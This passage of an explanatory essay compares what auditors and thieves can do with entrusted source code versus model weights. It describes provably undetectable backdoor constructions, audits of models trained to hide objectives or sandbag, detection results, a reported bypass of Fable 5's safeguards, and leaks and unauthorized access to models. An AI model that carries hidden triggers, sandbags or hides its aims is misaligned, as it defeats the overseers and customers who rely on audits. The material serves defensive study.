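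A holder without the developer's software is still at a disadvantage. A model trained with one set of tools may work less well with another, and a company that depends on the product would notice the difference. For most purposes, closing the gap takes a few weeks or months of engineering, and the gap is shrinking as free tools improve. The holder also lacks the developer's filters and monitoring, so a copy of the weights alone is a poorer product with fewer restrictions on its use.

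### Scarce chips

Access to chips is the strongest practical limit on what someone with a model's weights can do. A laptop can compile a small program, but the trillion-parameter model in the example needs a server that few people own. The most advanced chips are expensive, large buyers compete for them, and the United States restricts their export to some countries.

Even a well-funded laboratory runs short of computing power. When Los Alamos moved Venado to the classified network, it cut off some unclassified research projects that had been using the machine. The lab already had the weights and people who wanted to use them, but it still had to choose which research would get the computing power. It plans two successors, Mission and Vision. NNSA (2026) said in July that only a first server would arrive that summer, for testing, and that the two systems would be fully deployed in 2027 and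 2028, later than the summer 2026 date Vox had expected.

How much this narrows the difference depends on what the holder wants to do. A rival company hoping to sell a stolen model to millions of customers would need many servers, and its suppliers and customers would probably ask where the model came from. A group planning to run thousands of agents at once would also need many servers, so chip scarcity would limit both, at least for a while.

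Hardware requirements offer little protection against a small group that needs only a modest number of answers, such as help in planning one attack, because the group can rent a server by the hour. Renting leaves a customer record, and a cloud company could check who its customers are, but it would not usually know which model they were running. An organisation that already runs a large open-weight model needs no extra hardware, since it can load another model of similar size on the same machines.

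## What inspection of code and of weights can show

Anyone who runs a model can see how it responds to the inputs they try. Governments that asked to read the Windows source code also wanted to know how Windows would respond to inputs nobody had tried, because a backdoor does nothing until it is triggered. A careful reader can often learn this from source code but seldom from weights, although having the weights makes it possible to run tests that a hosted service does not allow.

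### Reading a function

A simplified login check in the programming language Python might look like this:

```python
def allow_login(user, password):
    if password == "heron-42":
        return True
    return password == stored_password(user)
```

A reviewer can trace which inputs lead to which result. The last line of the login code admits anyone whose password matches the one on file, but the two lines above it admit anyone who types "heron-42", whatever user name they give. By reading these lines, the reviewer finds both the backdoor and its trigger without having to guess the trigger.

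Reviewers also search for known flaws. Programmers have catalogued thousands of outdated components and dangerous patterns, such as passwords written into the code, and scanning tools check for them automatically.

A reviewer who has read the source code still needs to check that the program customers run was built from it. To do this, they compile the source with the vendor's tools and settings and compare the result with the shipped program byte by byte. If the two match, their findings about the source should also hold for the product.

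### How code review fails

A program rebuilt from its source code can match the shipped version exactly and still contain a backdoor that isn't in the source. *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, a 1984 lecture by Unix co-creator Ken Thompson, describes a compiler altered so that any login program it compiled would accept a secret password. When the altered compiler compiled a new compiler, it added both the login backdoor and the code for copying these changes into later compilers. Thompson could then delete the changes from the compiler's source code. A reviewer who read every line would find nothing, and rebuilding the login program with the altered compiler would reproduce the shipped version, including the backdoor.

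The xz backdoor of 2024 exploited a simpler gap between the code people review and the program they run. The xz software compresses files on most Linux systems. Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed to it for more than two years and became one of its maintainers. They hid harmful code in files that looked like test data, and put a script needed to activate it only in the packaged releases, not in the public repository where most reviewers would look. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that remote logins on a test machine were taking about half a second too long. He traced the delay to xz, but had to inspect its files to explain it.

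The British government had a closer equivalent of entrusted code. From 2010, a centre in Banbury examined the source code of Huawei equipment for British telephone networks. Its oversight board reported in 2018 and 2019 that it could give only limited assurance. One reason was that Huawei's build process made it hard to reproduce the shipped software, so even after years of privileged access, examiners could not be sure they had read the code that was running in the networks. They did find definite faults, such as 70 full copies of four different versions of OpenSSL, a common encryption library, in one product.

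Reviewers also miss faults in code they can read. The Heartbleed flaw was in OpenSSL's public code for about two years before anyone reported it. But engineers can address most of these failures. They can design software so that independent builders get identical programs from the same source, and they can check one compiler with a second, unrelated one. A reviewer who finds a backdoor can point to the lines, and other people can confirm it.

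### Reading a matrix

A layer of a neural network multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix, which is a grid of weights. A very small one might be:

```
 0.9   -0.4    0.2
-0.3    0.8    0.5
```

If the inputs are 1, 2 and 1, the first row gives 0.9 − 0.8 + 0.2 = 0.3 and the second gives −0.3 + 1.6 + 0.5 = 1.8. The next layer works on 0.3 and 1.8. If someone changes the weight 0.5 to 0.7, the second result becomes 2.0. That change could be an improvement, harmless noise or part of a backdoor. The matrix alone doesn't show which, because that depends on what the three inputs represent and what later layers do with the results.

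A reviewer can trace a network's arithmetic exactly for one input, but this reveals little about how it will handle the next. A secret password in a login function has its own line of code, while a network's rule for responding to a rare trigger may be spread over thousands of weights that also process ordinary inputs. Reviewers also can't search for a list of dangerous values, since a weight of 0.7 is harmless in one place and may matter in another.

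Comparing two versions of a model's weights is no easier than inspecting one. A programmer who receives a code update can list the changed lines and read only those, but fine-tuning can slightly change every weight, so a list of the changes could include the whole model.

Weights allow a more reliable check than source code that a customer is running what an auditor tested. The customer can compute a short fingerprint of the weights file and compare it with that of the audited file. No compiler comes between the two, which leaves less room for Thompson's trick. If the model runs on someone else's machine, the customer needs attestation, a signed report from the chip. But the fingerprint cannot show how the developer produced the weights. To check that, an auditor would have to repeat the training, which few could afford for a leading model. Even a faithful repeat would usually give somewhat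 different weights, because large clusters of chips do not always add numbers in the same order.

### A proof that some backdoors cannot be found

Better tools might one day make weights readable, but there is a mathematical limit on what any tool can guarantee. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, to approve or refuse loans. The company secretly wants to be able to get any application approved by changing a few insignificant digits in it.

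Their first theorem covers a bank that can only query the model. It assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, as most of modern cryptography also assumes. Under that assumption, a dishonest trainer can add a backdoor to any classifier so that no efficient tester can find even one input where it differs from the clean version. ("Efficient" means that the tester's running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem.)

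The construction uses digital signatures, codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The trainer builds a check into the classifier that treats some digits of each application as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the check overrides the normal decision. Random testing will practically never produce a valid signature. Someone who reads the weights might notice the check, since the construction does not hide it, but could not trigger the override without the key.

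The second theorem is more surprising, because the bank may inspect everything, including the weights and training data. It applies to certain small networks with a single hidden layer. One of them computes

h(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ cos( 2π (gᵢ·x + bᵢ) ) )

The application x is a list of numbers, and the sign of the sum is the decision. An honest trainer draws the lists gᵢ and the shifts bᵢ at random, leaves them fixed, and trains only the wᵢ. A dishonest trainer draws gᵢ that look random but are chosen so that, for some secret list k, every product gᵢ·k is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding k to an application then changes the angle in each cosine by half a turn, plus whole turns that have no effect. Since cos(θ + π) = −cos θ, every term changes sign and the decision reverses.

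Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no efficient algorithm can tell the crafted numbers from ordinary random ones, provided certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are as hard as cryptographers believe. They proved a similar result for another kind of one-layer network, assuming a faint pattern in just a few of many noisy variables is hard to find. The trainer can follow the agreed method on the agreed data and tamper only with the random numbers.

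Neither theorem shows that today's language models contain such backdoors, or that inspection could not find any they do contain. The proofs concern classifiers, not models that generate text. The second theorem also requires the first layer's weights to stay as the trainer sampled them, but developers of language models train all the layers. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether that backdoor would survive further training. The signature backdoor can be built to survive it, but they proved only that queries would not reveal it.

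The threat is also limited because many attackers cannot write weights directly and can only poison the training data, for instance by adding examples that pair a trigger with a harmful answer. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that if the trigger rule enters the model only through the labels of such examples, a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can work out the rule. In the simplest case, the defender does this by repeating the attacker's training. Experiments on four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters agreed with the proof.

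This helps less than it seems to, because the defender needs examples of the trigger, which a customer with a suspicious model lacks. Kaneko's result also concerns reconstructing the rule, not detecting that one exists. It gives little reassurance to a government that distrusts the developer, because a developer controls the weights and the random numbers as well as the data.

### Audits for hidden aims

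The theorems describe the worst case, but researchers have also tested auditors on language models with deliberately planted hidden behaviour. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a secret aim. Developers often use a second program, called a reward model, to score a model's answers during training. The researchers taught their model about supposed errors in reward models and trained it to exploit some of them. The model came to do whatever it had been taught would score well, even where users would not want it.

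Four teams then had three days to find out what was wrong with the model, without knowing its aim. Three teams had the weights and the training data, while the fourth could only send queries. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) notes that only the fourth team failed. The successful teams' methods included searches of the training data, prompts designed to expose the aim, and tools that link activity inside the network to recognisable concepts.

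The winning teams had the training data as well as the weights, so this game doesn't show how much they could have found with the weights alone, although it is often described as a success for access to weights. A bank that receives a closed model would not normally get its training data. The teams also examined only one model, which did have a problem, so they could not have flagged a harmless model by mistake.

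*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors could detect models that sandbag, meaning that they perform worse on a test than they are able to. At the UK AI Security Institute, one team prepared five models, some of which hid abilities while the others had odd but harmless habits, such as overusing double negatives. The auditors could read the models' internal activity but not train them. After 160 person-hours, they had classified only one of the five correctly and had wrongly labelled all three harmless models as sandbagging. In a second phase they could also train the models, and they classified two correctly, still below the average of 2.5 expected from tossing a coin for each model.

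*AuditBench* replaced the human auditors with an AI agent so that Sheshadri and colleagues could repeat the exercise many times. They built 56 versions of a 70-billion-parameter Meta model. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a preference for Russia's interests, and most were trained not to reveal it. The agent could make ten guesses per attempt. With ordinary chat, it identified the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool raised this to 58%. That tool used another model to write the openings of many texts, which the tested model then continued outside the usual chat format.

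Tools for inspecting the model's internals did worse than this. On average, they helped somewhat with the easiest targets and hurt slightly with the hardest. One tool, meant to make the model more honest, often made it report faults it did not have, so the agent followed false leads. The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by the standards of late 2026, and a stronger one might use the same tools better. All 56 models had something to find, so the benchmark cannot measure a false-alarm rate either.

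### Detecting backdoors from the weights

*Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) provides the most careful measurement of both kinds of error. It considers a team that trusts a model and receives an updated version from a supplier. Bulut fine-tuned a small Google model, with 270 million parameters, more than 1,500 times. In the main backdoored versions, a secret phrase made the model write code that contacted the wrong internet host, one ending in ".invalid" instead of ".test".

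The method has two steps. First, a script subtracts the old weights from the new and works out which words the change makes the model favour, without running any text through the model. It lists these words on one page, alongside figures from clean updates. Second, a language model, GPT-6 Astra, reads the page and a description of what the update was supposed to do. The page can show the effect of the secret phrase but cannot reveal the phrase itself. On one page, for example, a row showed that where the old model was about to write "test", the update pushed it towards "invalid", which none of 22 clean updates did.

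Bulut also tried an alternative that does run the models but needs little compute. It gives both versions the same six tasks with their correct answers and lists the words that the update makes more likely. The table shows both methods and a study by Zeng and colleagues (2026) that Bulut summarises. Zeng and colleagues planted backdoors by editing a few neurons in models of 8 to 31 billion parameters, and let AI auditors both inspect the weights and run the model.

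| Test | What the auditor used | Backdoored models flagged | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulut, all layers fine-tuned | Weights | 40 of 47 | 7 of 320 |
| Bulut, all layers fine-tuned | Word probabilities on six tasks | 46 of 47 | 1 of 240 |
| Bulut, small add-on matrices | Weights | 0 of 48 | 0 of 48 |
| Bulut, small add-on matrices | Word probabilities on six tasks | 41 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
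| Zeng and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra | Weights and running the model | 73% of 114 | 1 of 103, no verdict on the rest |
| Zeng and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 | Weights and running the model | 56% of 114 | 2 of 103 |

Finding 40 of 47 backdoors without running the model is a real advance, but the test favored the method because the attacker did not know about it and Bulut designed the page around this type of backdoor. The method did much worse on other types, finding none of the 12 backdoors that changed a single character of the host name and 2 of the 16 harmful ones of types that another AI model had proposed. GPT-6 Astra did not clearly beat a simple script that read the same page. When the supplier delivered the update as small matrices added to the old model, a common way to fine-tune, reading the weights found nothing.

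The method also needs an earlier version that the customer already trusts. A bank that receives a closed model for the first time has no such version. It could compare later updates with the first delivery, but if the developer planted the backdoor before that delivery, both versions contain it.

When backdoors are rare, even a detector with a low false-alarm rate can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose one update in a thousand has a backdoor, and a detector performs as Bulut's did on weights, catching 85% of backdoored updates and flagging 2.2% of clean ones. Among 100,000 updates, it would catch 85 of the 100 with backdoors and wrongly flag about 2,200 clean ones, so fewer than 4% of its alarms would be real. A code reviewer can tell whether an alarm is real by reading the suspect line. Bulut's method identifies the suspected change, so a customer could test for it, but the test might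 show nothing without the trigger.

False alarms also depend on how the clean models were trained. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), a detector wrongly flagged two of six clean models, both trained at a lower learning rate than the models used to set its threshold. Adjusting for the size of the weight changes removed both errors, and the detector still caught all 50 backdoored models in that test. A customer that does not know how its supplier trained an update could easily get similar false alarms.

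IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, ran the longest programme of this kind. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), found that statistical analysis of weights worked best on small models and much less well on large ones. Working backwards from a model's behaviour to find the trigger did better but took far more computing. Clean models also pick up accidental shortcuts that behave much like planted triggers, which led to false alarms.

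Most of the programme's tests used triggers that worked nearly every time. Four detectors had perfect scores, but when the evaluators tried them on language models with less reliable triggers, their results varied widely and at worst fell to about chance. That test included only 12 backdoored models. The programme did not cover models above roughly seven billion parameters, and leading closed models are almost certainly much larger.

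Searching for triggers is also difficult. For *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models with up to 70 billion parameters. Three search methods that used the weights never recovered the planted trigger. Trying about 24,000 candidate tokens (words or parts of words) did recover it wherever the backdoor worked well, but the researchers had included the trigger among the candidates. A customer could try each token in a model's vocabulary individually, but 24,000 tokens can form nearly 14 trillion three-token phrases.

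An auditor may be able to find signs of a backdoor by testing inputs that only resemble its trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a detector that compares models' internal activity on groups of inputs. The group containing the trigger stood out in all eight backdoored models tested. For a backdoor triggered by obsessive writing about Harry Potter, ordinary writing about Harry Potter and obsessive writing about other fiction also stood out. This helps an auditor only if somebody thinks of testing a related topic.

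Microsoft's security team also said in February that it had developed a practical scanner that uses three signals to reliably flag backdoors in open-weight models with few false alarms, according to The Hacker News (2026). A customer would want to know how the scanner performs on large models and against an attacker who has studied it.

### Tests that need more than queries

Access to weights can still help with assurance. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) lists which tests auditors can run with each kind of access. With queries alone, they can use test questions and search for harmful answers by trial and error. With full access, they can also read activations (the numbers each layer produces as the model runs) and compute gradients, which make the search for failures much faster by showing how a small change to an input would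 change the output. They can also train the model a little to see whether it has abilities it does not normally show.

Later experiments support parts of this argument. Taylor and colleagues found that training on one correct answer restored full performance in every model that was hiding an ability. The training sometimes also improved models that were hiding nothing, so it removed sandbagging more reliably than it proved it. In the IARPA programme, simple classifiers that read activations could usually detect when a backdoor was operating, but they had been trained on examples of the trigger. On average, the best classifier for each backdoor ranked a triggered input above an ordinary one about 94% of the time.

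Others emphasize queries more. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an audit needs at least query access, because queries show how the system behaves in practice. In 2021, Google told the European Union that testing inputs and outputs would always be a better way to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, a claim that Casper and colleagues called unsubstantiated. The results since then are mixed. Bulut's comparison of outputs worked better than reading the weights, and in *AuditBench* the best tools only sent text to the model. But those tools needed options that many hosted services withhold, such as choosing the first words of an answer or dropping the chat format. A customer that runs the weights itself has these options automatically.

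An auditor can have nearly all of these advantages without taking a copy. Casper and colleagues describe an arrangement in which auditors run whatever tests they like on the developer's system but cannot copy the weights. Of the techniques they list, this rules out only copying. The arrangement resembles Microsoft's Transparency Centers, where officials examine Windows code on the company's premises. A government that wants only assurance therefore has little reason to ask for a copy of the weights, and a developer has little reason to risk a leak by providing one. A government that does not trust the developer to show it the right model has more reason to ask, but it can instead take a fingerprint of the tested file and compare it with the fingerprint of the file it later uses.

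### What a customer, a rival and an attacker learn

A customer can learn more from source code than from weights, as long as it can confirm that the shipped program matches the code. For a model, records of how the developer trained it are probably more useful than the weights. Casper and colleagues recommend giving auditors the training data, methods and internal test results, and the three winning teams in the Anthropic game had training data. Dahlgren suggested that open weights, like open-source software, make it easier for outsiders to detect vulnerabilities. Freund, for example, found the xz backdoor although nobody had assigned him to look for it. Open weights may bring the same benefit when thousands of people are probing a model, but only the recipient's staff can examine an entrusted copy.

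A rival seeking know-how also gains more from code, provided it can afford to train models. The weights show the size and arrangement of the layers and carry traces of the training data. When an agent in *AuditBench* had one model write the user's side of a conversation, the model produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic. This revealed the kind of conversation it had trained on and led the agent to the model's hidden habit of praising Anthropic's researchers. A rival with two successive versions of a model can learn more by comparing them. In a study that Sheshadri and colleagues cite, an AI agent could infer the subject of a narrow fine-tune from changes in activations.

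Such clues leave out large parts of the training recipe, including how the developer filtered its data, in what order it trained, and which experiments failed. Training code and internal documents contain much of this information.

Source code is more useful than weights to an attacker looking for weaknesses in the service around a model, such as its login system or the software that gives it access to files. The attacker can find the exact line at fault, and AI systems have made that search much faster. Weights are more useful for attacking the model itself, even though nobody can find a weakness by reading them. An attacker with a private copy can run an automated search for inputs that defeat the model's refusals, for as long as they like and without the developer seeing the attempts.

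Hughes and colleagues saw such searches succeed readily. The methods that never found the planted triggers kept finding other text that made the models comply with harmful requests. The poisoning had made those models unusually easy to break, so the same search would probably take longer on a well-protected model. But an input that works on a bank's copy will usually work on the developer's hosted service if both run the same weights, unless a filter there blocks it. A leak from one customer can therefore expose the developer's other customers too, and the weakness may be harder to repair than a faulty line of code.

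## Leaks by trusted recipients and what can be undone afterwards

Source code and weights have both leaked from their holders, and what the owners could do afterwards differed greatly. Of the five cases below, two involve code, two involve weights, and one involves outsiders who used a closed model for at least two weeks without having a copy.

| Case | Who held the files | How outsiders got in | What the owner did | What outsiders could still do |
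|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows source code, 2004 | Mainsoft, a partner | Someone probably took the code from a Mainsoft computer | Called in the FBI and wrote to downloaders | Read part of the code and look for flaws |
| Claude Code source code, 2026 | Anthropic itself | Anthropic put the code in a public release by mistake | Sent takedown notices and fixed a flaw | Read and imitate the code |
| LLaMA weights, 2023 | Researchers whom Meta had approved | Someone shared a copy over BitTorrent | Sent takedown notices | Run and retrain the model |
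| "miqu" weights, 2024 | A customer of Mistral | The customer's employee posted a copy | Confirmed the leak and left the files up | Run and retrain the model |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | Anthropic and its partners | A group guessed the model's web address | Investigated | Use the model for as long as their access lasted |

### Two leaks of source code

The software company Mainsoft had licensed Windows source code from Microsoft since 1994 and used it to help customers run Windows software on Unix. In February 2004, parts of the code for Windows 2000 and Windows NT 4.0 appeared on file-sharing networks. *Windows Source Leak Traces Back to Mainsoft* (Mook, 2004) reported that the leak contained 30,915 files, dated July 2000, and apparently came from a Linux computer that Mainsoft used for development. The security specialist Chris Wysopal told eWeek that an intruder had most likely broken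 into a badly secured machine.

Microsoft (2004) said that nobody had breached its network and that the leak was unrelated to its Government Security Program or its Shared Source Initiative, which covered other code-sharing licences. The statement does not name Mainsoft, but Thurrott (2004), in *Microsoft updates code leak statement, fingers Mainsoft*, reported that Microsoft separately acknowledged its partner Mainsoft as the source. Mainsoft's access predated both programmes by several years, so Microsoft could say that they had not failed even though a trusted outside company had lost a copy.

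Nobody could use the leaked files as a substitute for Windows. Directions on Microsoft (2004) described them as a small portion of the complete code, and Microsoft said they were not enough to build a running version. The law firm Pinsent Masons cited reports that put the share at up to 15%. The code could still help attackers. Four days after Microsoft learned of the leak, it began investigating an attack on its Internet Explorer browser that someone had reportedly worked out by studying the files. Microsoft had already found the flaw it exploited and fixed it in the browser's latest version, so it told customers with older versions to upgrade.

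Anthropic leaked the source code of Claude Code, its coding agent, without any recipient's involvement. According to *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (Nolan, 2026), the company uploaded the original code to NPM, a platform where developers share software, when it meant to upload only the finished program. The mistake, which came to light on 31 March 2026, exposed 512,000 lines of code by the usual count, in roughly 1,900 files, but no weights or customer data. Anthropic had made a similar mistake with an early version in February 2025.

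Copies of Claude Code's source code spread across GitHub, the main site for sharing code, within hours. Anthropic sent takedown notices, one of which removed thousands of projects, including lawful copies of material that Anthropic had published itself. The company withdrew most of that notice. Programmers used coding agents to rewrite the tool in other programming languages. Within days, a security firm reported that Claude Code stopped enforcing a user's list of forbidden commands when someone chained more than fifty commands together. Anthropic fixed the flaw in an update, but competitors could still study how the tool worked.

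### Two leaks of weights

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters. It gave the weights to researchers who applied for them and accepted a licence that ruled out commercial use. About a week later, someone posted a link on the message board 4chan to a copy on BitTorrent, a system in which people who download a file pass pieces of it directly to one another. Meta kept supplying approved researchers and sent takedown notices to websites. By mid-March, hobbyists were running the smaller versions on laptops.

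One of Mistral's models leaked through a customer. In late January 2024 an anonymous user posted files called "miqu-1-70b" on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models. Users found that the model came close to GPT-4, then the leading model, on one benchmark, and guessed that the name stood for "Mistral quantized". Quantising a model means storing its weights with fewer digits so that it runs on cheaper machines. VentureBeat reported that Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, then confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked an old model. Mistral had made it by further training Meta's Llama 2.

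Mensch left a comment on Hugging Face suggesting that whoever posted the files might credit Mistral, but he did not demand that Hugging Face remove them. In the discussion under his comment, titled *Might consider attribution*, one user observed that people had already converted the files back to a more precise format several times, and that anyone could now train the model further. Anyone with the right hardware who downloaded miqu had a working model that day, whereas people who downloaded the Windows code in 2004 had only part of a product, which would not run.

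These cases give only a rough idea of *p*, the chance that a recipient's copy leaks. Mainsoft had access to Windows code for about ten years before the known leak. Meta's weights, which many researchers held, leaked in about a week. Mistral's leaked about four months after the model's main training ended, although the company had shared them with only "a few selected customers". Demand may explain the difference better than file type, since thousands of hobbyists wanted a strong language model they could run at home. Owners hear mainly about copies that someone posts openly. A government that stole weights would have reason to keep quiet, so public cases probably understate the rate.

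### Identifying who leaked a copy

Investigators could trace the Windows leak to Mainsoft because details in the files pointed to the company. Source code contains many such clues, including programmers' names, comments and folder paths. An owner can also add clues deliberately, for example by giving each recipient a version with slightly different comments.

A developer can give each customer slightly different numbers, even though weights contain no comments to vary. Suppose one weight is 0.73124 and changing its last digit has no noticeable effect on the model. The developer could leave it alone in one customer's copy and change it to 0.73125 in another's. Ten weights with two possible values each are enough to tell 1,024 customers apart.

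A mark this small is easy to remove, since rounding the weights to two decimal places gives 0.73 in both copies. A sturdier mark consists of slight changes to many thousands of weights in a secret pattern, which a statistical test may still detect after rounding. Further training can weaken that pattern, and two customers who compare their copies can see where the copies differ.

Mistral is the best-known developer to have said that it watermarked a leaked copy. Mensch described the miqu files as "quantised (and watermarked)", which is the only public evidence for the watermark. He did not say what kind of watermark it was or whether it led Mistral to the customer. A user replying to his comment on Hugging Face asked whether the leaker had removed the watermark by quantising the model. Another replied that Mistral itself had given some partners a quantised version, in which case the watermark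 could have survived, but nobody from the company confirmed this. Mistral had so few customers that it might have found the source by asking them.

Marking copies also interferes with fingerprint checks, which work only if the customer's file is identical to the one an auditor tested. If each customer's copy is slightly different, the auditor has to vouch for every copy separately.

A developer that identifies the leaker can end the contract, go to court and withhold the next model. The prospect of being caught may also make recipients more careful, but none of this removes the leaked model from other people's machines.

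### Cutting off access to a hosted model

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but limited access to selected organisations, mainly so they could repair their own systems, because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. A small group from a private online forum began using it the day it was announced, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reports that the group guessed the model's web address from the pattern of Anthropic's other addresses. An employee of one of Anthropic's contractors appears to have helped. Anthropic said it had no evidence that the intrusion went beyond the contractor's systems.

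Because the group could send requests to the model but did not have the weights, Anthropic could stop them by cancelling the contractor's credentials or changing the model's address. It is less clear whether Anthropic did so promptly, since Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, wrote on 23 April that the group reportedly still had access. An owner can cut off only the users it notices, and this group had been using the model for two weeks when Bloomberg reported it.

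David Lindner, security chief at the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access, and that "It was bound to happen." His point also applies to entrusted weights, because the risk of a leak depends on the number of people who can reach the file as well as the number of customers. If 5,000 people each have a one in 10,000 chance of letting an outsider in during a year, there is about a 39% chance that at least one of them will. An outsider who gets the weights can keep them, whereas access to a hosted service lasts only until someone notices the intrusion.

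The June export order that led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is firmer evidence that a developer can withdraw a hosted model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Nolan's *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic’s Mythos model* (2026) reports, citing a person familiar with the company, that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. Constantin's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (2026) reports that some early testers, including Cisco, kept the older Mythos Preview after the shutdown, while the European Union's cybersecurity agency lost its access.

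Anthropic also addressed the fault that had alarmed officials. Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that made the model identify flaws in software. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company trained a new filter, which blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, and restored access on 1 July. With the new filter, more harmless coding requests are blocked too. The filter runs alongside the model, so Anthropic could protect the hosted service without finding or correcting the cause in the weights, but someone with a leaked copy could run it without the filter.

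The recall also covered cloud partners, since Anthropic later had to restore access on the platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. AWS keeps developers' models in accounts it runs itself, so a recall there depends on AWS's cooperation. Unlike a thief, a large company subject to the same government order can be expected to cooperate.

A developer's power to recall a model also gives customers a reason to want their own copy. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, said after the June order that others can unplug infrastructure they control. But if a customer's own copy leaks, the developer cannot switch it off. Developers have tried to avoid this trade-off by keeping control of the keys that unlock the weights.

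### Patching a flaw

A leak can help people attack the vendor's customers, and it can let people use the stolen copy for their own ends. The vendor can do much more about the attacks than about use of the copy.

Suppose a leak of source code reveals a flaw in a program with one million installations. The vendor releases a patch, and every 30 days half of the remaining unpatched installations receive it. The share still exposed after *t* days is

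exposed share = (1/2)^(*t*/30)

After 30 days, 500,000 installations are exposed. This falls to 125,000, or 12.5%, after 90 days and to below 16,000 after 180 days. On average, an installation remains exposed for about 43 days after the patch comes out.

Real customers update less regularly than this, and some never update, perhaps because the machine is old or forgotten. If 5% of installations never receive the patch and the rest follow the same pattern, nearly 17% are still exposed after 90 days. The calculation also starts on the day the vendor releases the patch, and attackers may have found the flaw in the leaked code weeks earlier. Each further flaw needs its own patch. Even so, the danger from any one flaw shrinks as customers update, and the vendor can speed this up with automatic updates.

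Leaked weights expose a developer's customers in a similar way. If an attacker uses a private copy to find inputs that also get past the hosted service's refusals, the developer can respond with a better filter, as Anthropic did for Fable 5. The developer can apply the filter to everyone on the hosted service at once, but customers that run the model on their own isolated machines have to install it themselves.

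A developer cannot patch a leaked copy of a model, so a person who downloaded LLaMA in March 2023 can still run the same model today. Code leaks cannot be fully undone either, since Anthropic cannot make competitors forget how Claude Code works. What competitors learn from it mostly costs Anthropic money, though, and the leaked version becomes less useful as the product changes. A leaked model with dangerous abilities can harm people who have never dealt with its developer.

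### How long a leaked model stays scarce

A leaked model keeps its full ability, but it adds little risk once somebody publishes an equally good open-weight model. Some people conclude that a leak matters only briefly, because open-weight models now follow closed ones so closely.

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) puts the gap in hacking skills between leading open-weight models and the frontier at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI gave models 70 short tasks, such as working out how a compiled program functions or exploiting a flaw in a website. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, in February.

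AISI also tested the models on multi-step attacks in simulated company networks. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. In these networks, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5 from November 2025, which puts it nearly seven months behind. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has few such networks. It also made no special effort to maximise the open-weight models' performance, so their lag may be slightly shorter than measured.

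The lag could differ for other abilities, but it is similar on a broader measure. The research group Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models have been an average of four months behind on its index of general capability since January 2026.

For a leak, the lag matters only from the day the model gets out:

months of scarcity = lag − the model's age when it leaks

If the result is negative, the leak adds no scarce ability. With a lag of four to seven months, a model that leaks one month after its release stays scarce for another three to six months, and one that leaks after five months stays scarce for two months at most. If a customer receives a model a month before its public release and leaks it immediately, it stays scarce for five to eight months.

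The table combines this with the patching example, for a model that leaks on its release day and a flaw that the vendor patches the same day.

| Days since the leak | Installations still exposed to the flaw | Ability of the leaked model | Equal open-weight model available? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | No |
| 90 | 12.5% | 100% | No |
| 120 | 6.25% | 100% | Yes, if the lag is four months |
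| 210 | 0.8% | 100% | Yes, even if the lag is seven months |

The two leaks of weights fit this pattern. Meta published Llama 2 for anyone to download less than five months after LLaMA leaked. It published Llama 3 less than three months after miqu appeared. Most people then had little reason to run a stolen model of uncertain quality.

The average lag between closed and open-weight models may not hold for the models that developers guard most closely. AISI measured how fast open-weight models caught up with closed models released up to February 2026. It warned that the result does not predict when they will match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which in April made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen. The average is least reliable for a model far ahead of the rest, and leaking such a model would also do the most harm.

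A few months can also be enough for serious damage. Mythos Preview found thousands of unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, and Mozilla used it to find and fix 271 in Firefox. Anthropic gave defenders early access so they could fix such flaws before attackers had similar tools. In the patching example, attackers who get a comparable model on the day a patch is released find every installation still vulnerable, compared with 6.25% four months later. They can also exploit every flaw that nobody has patched yet.

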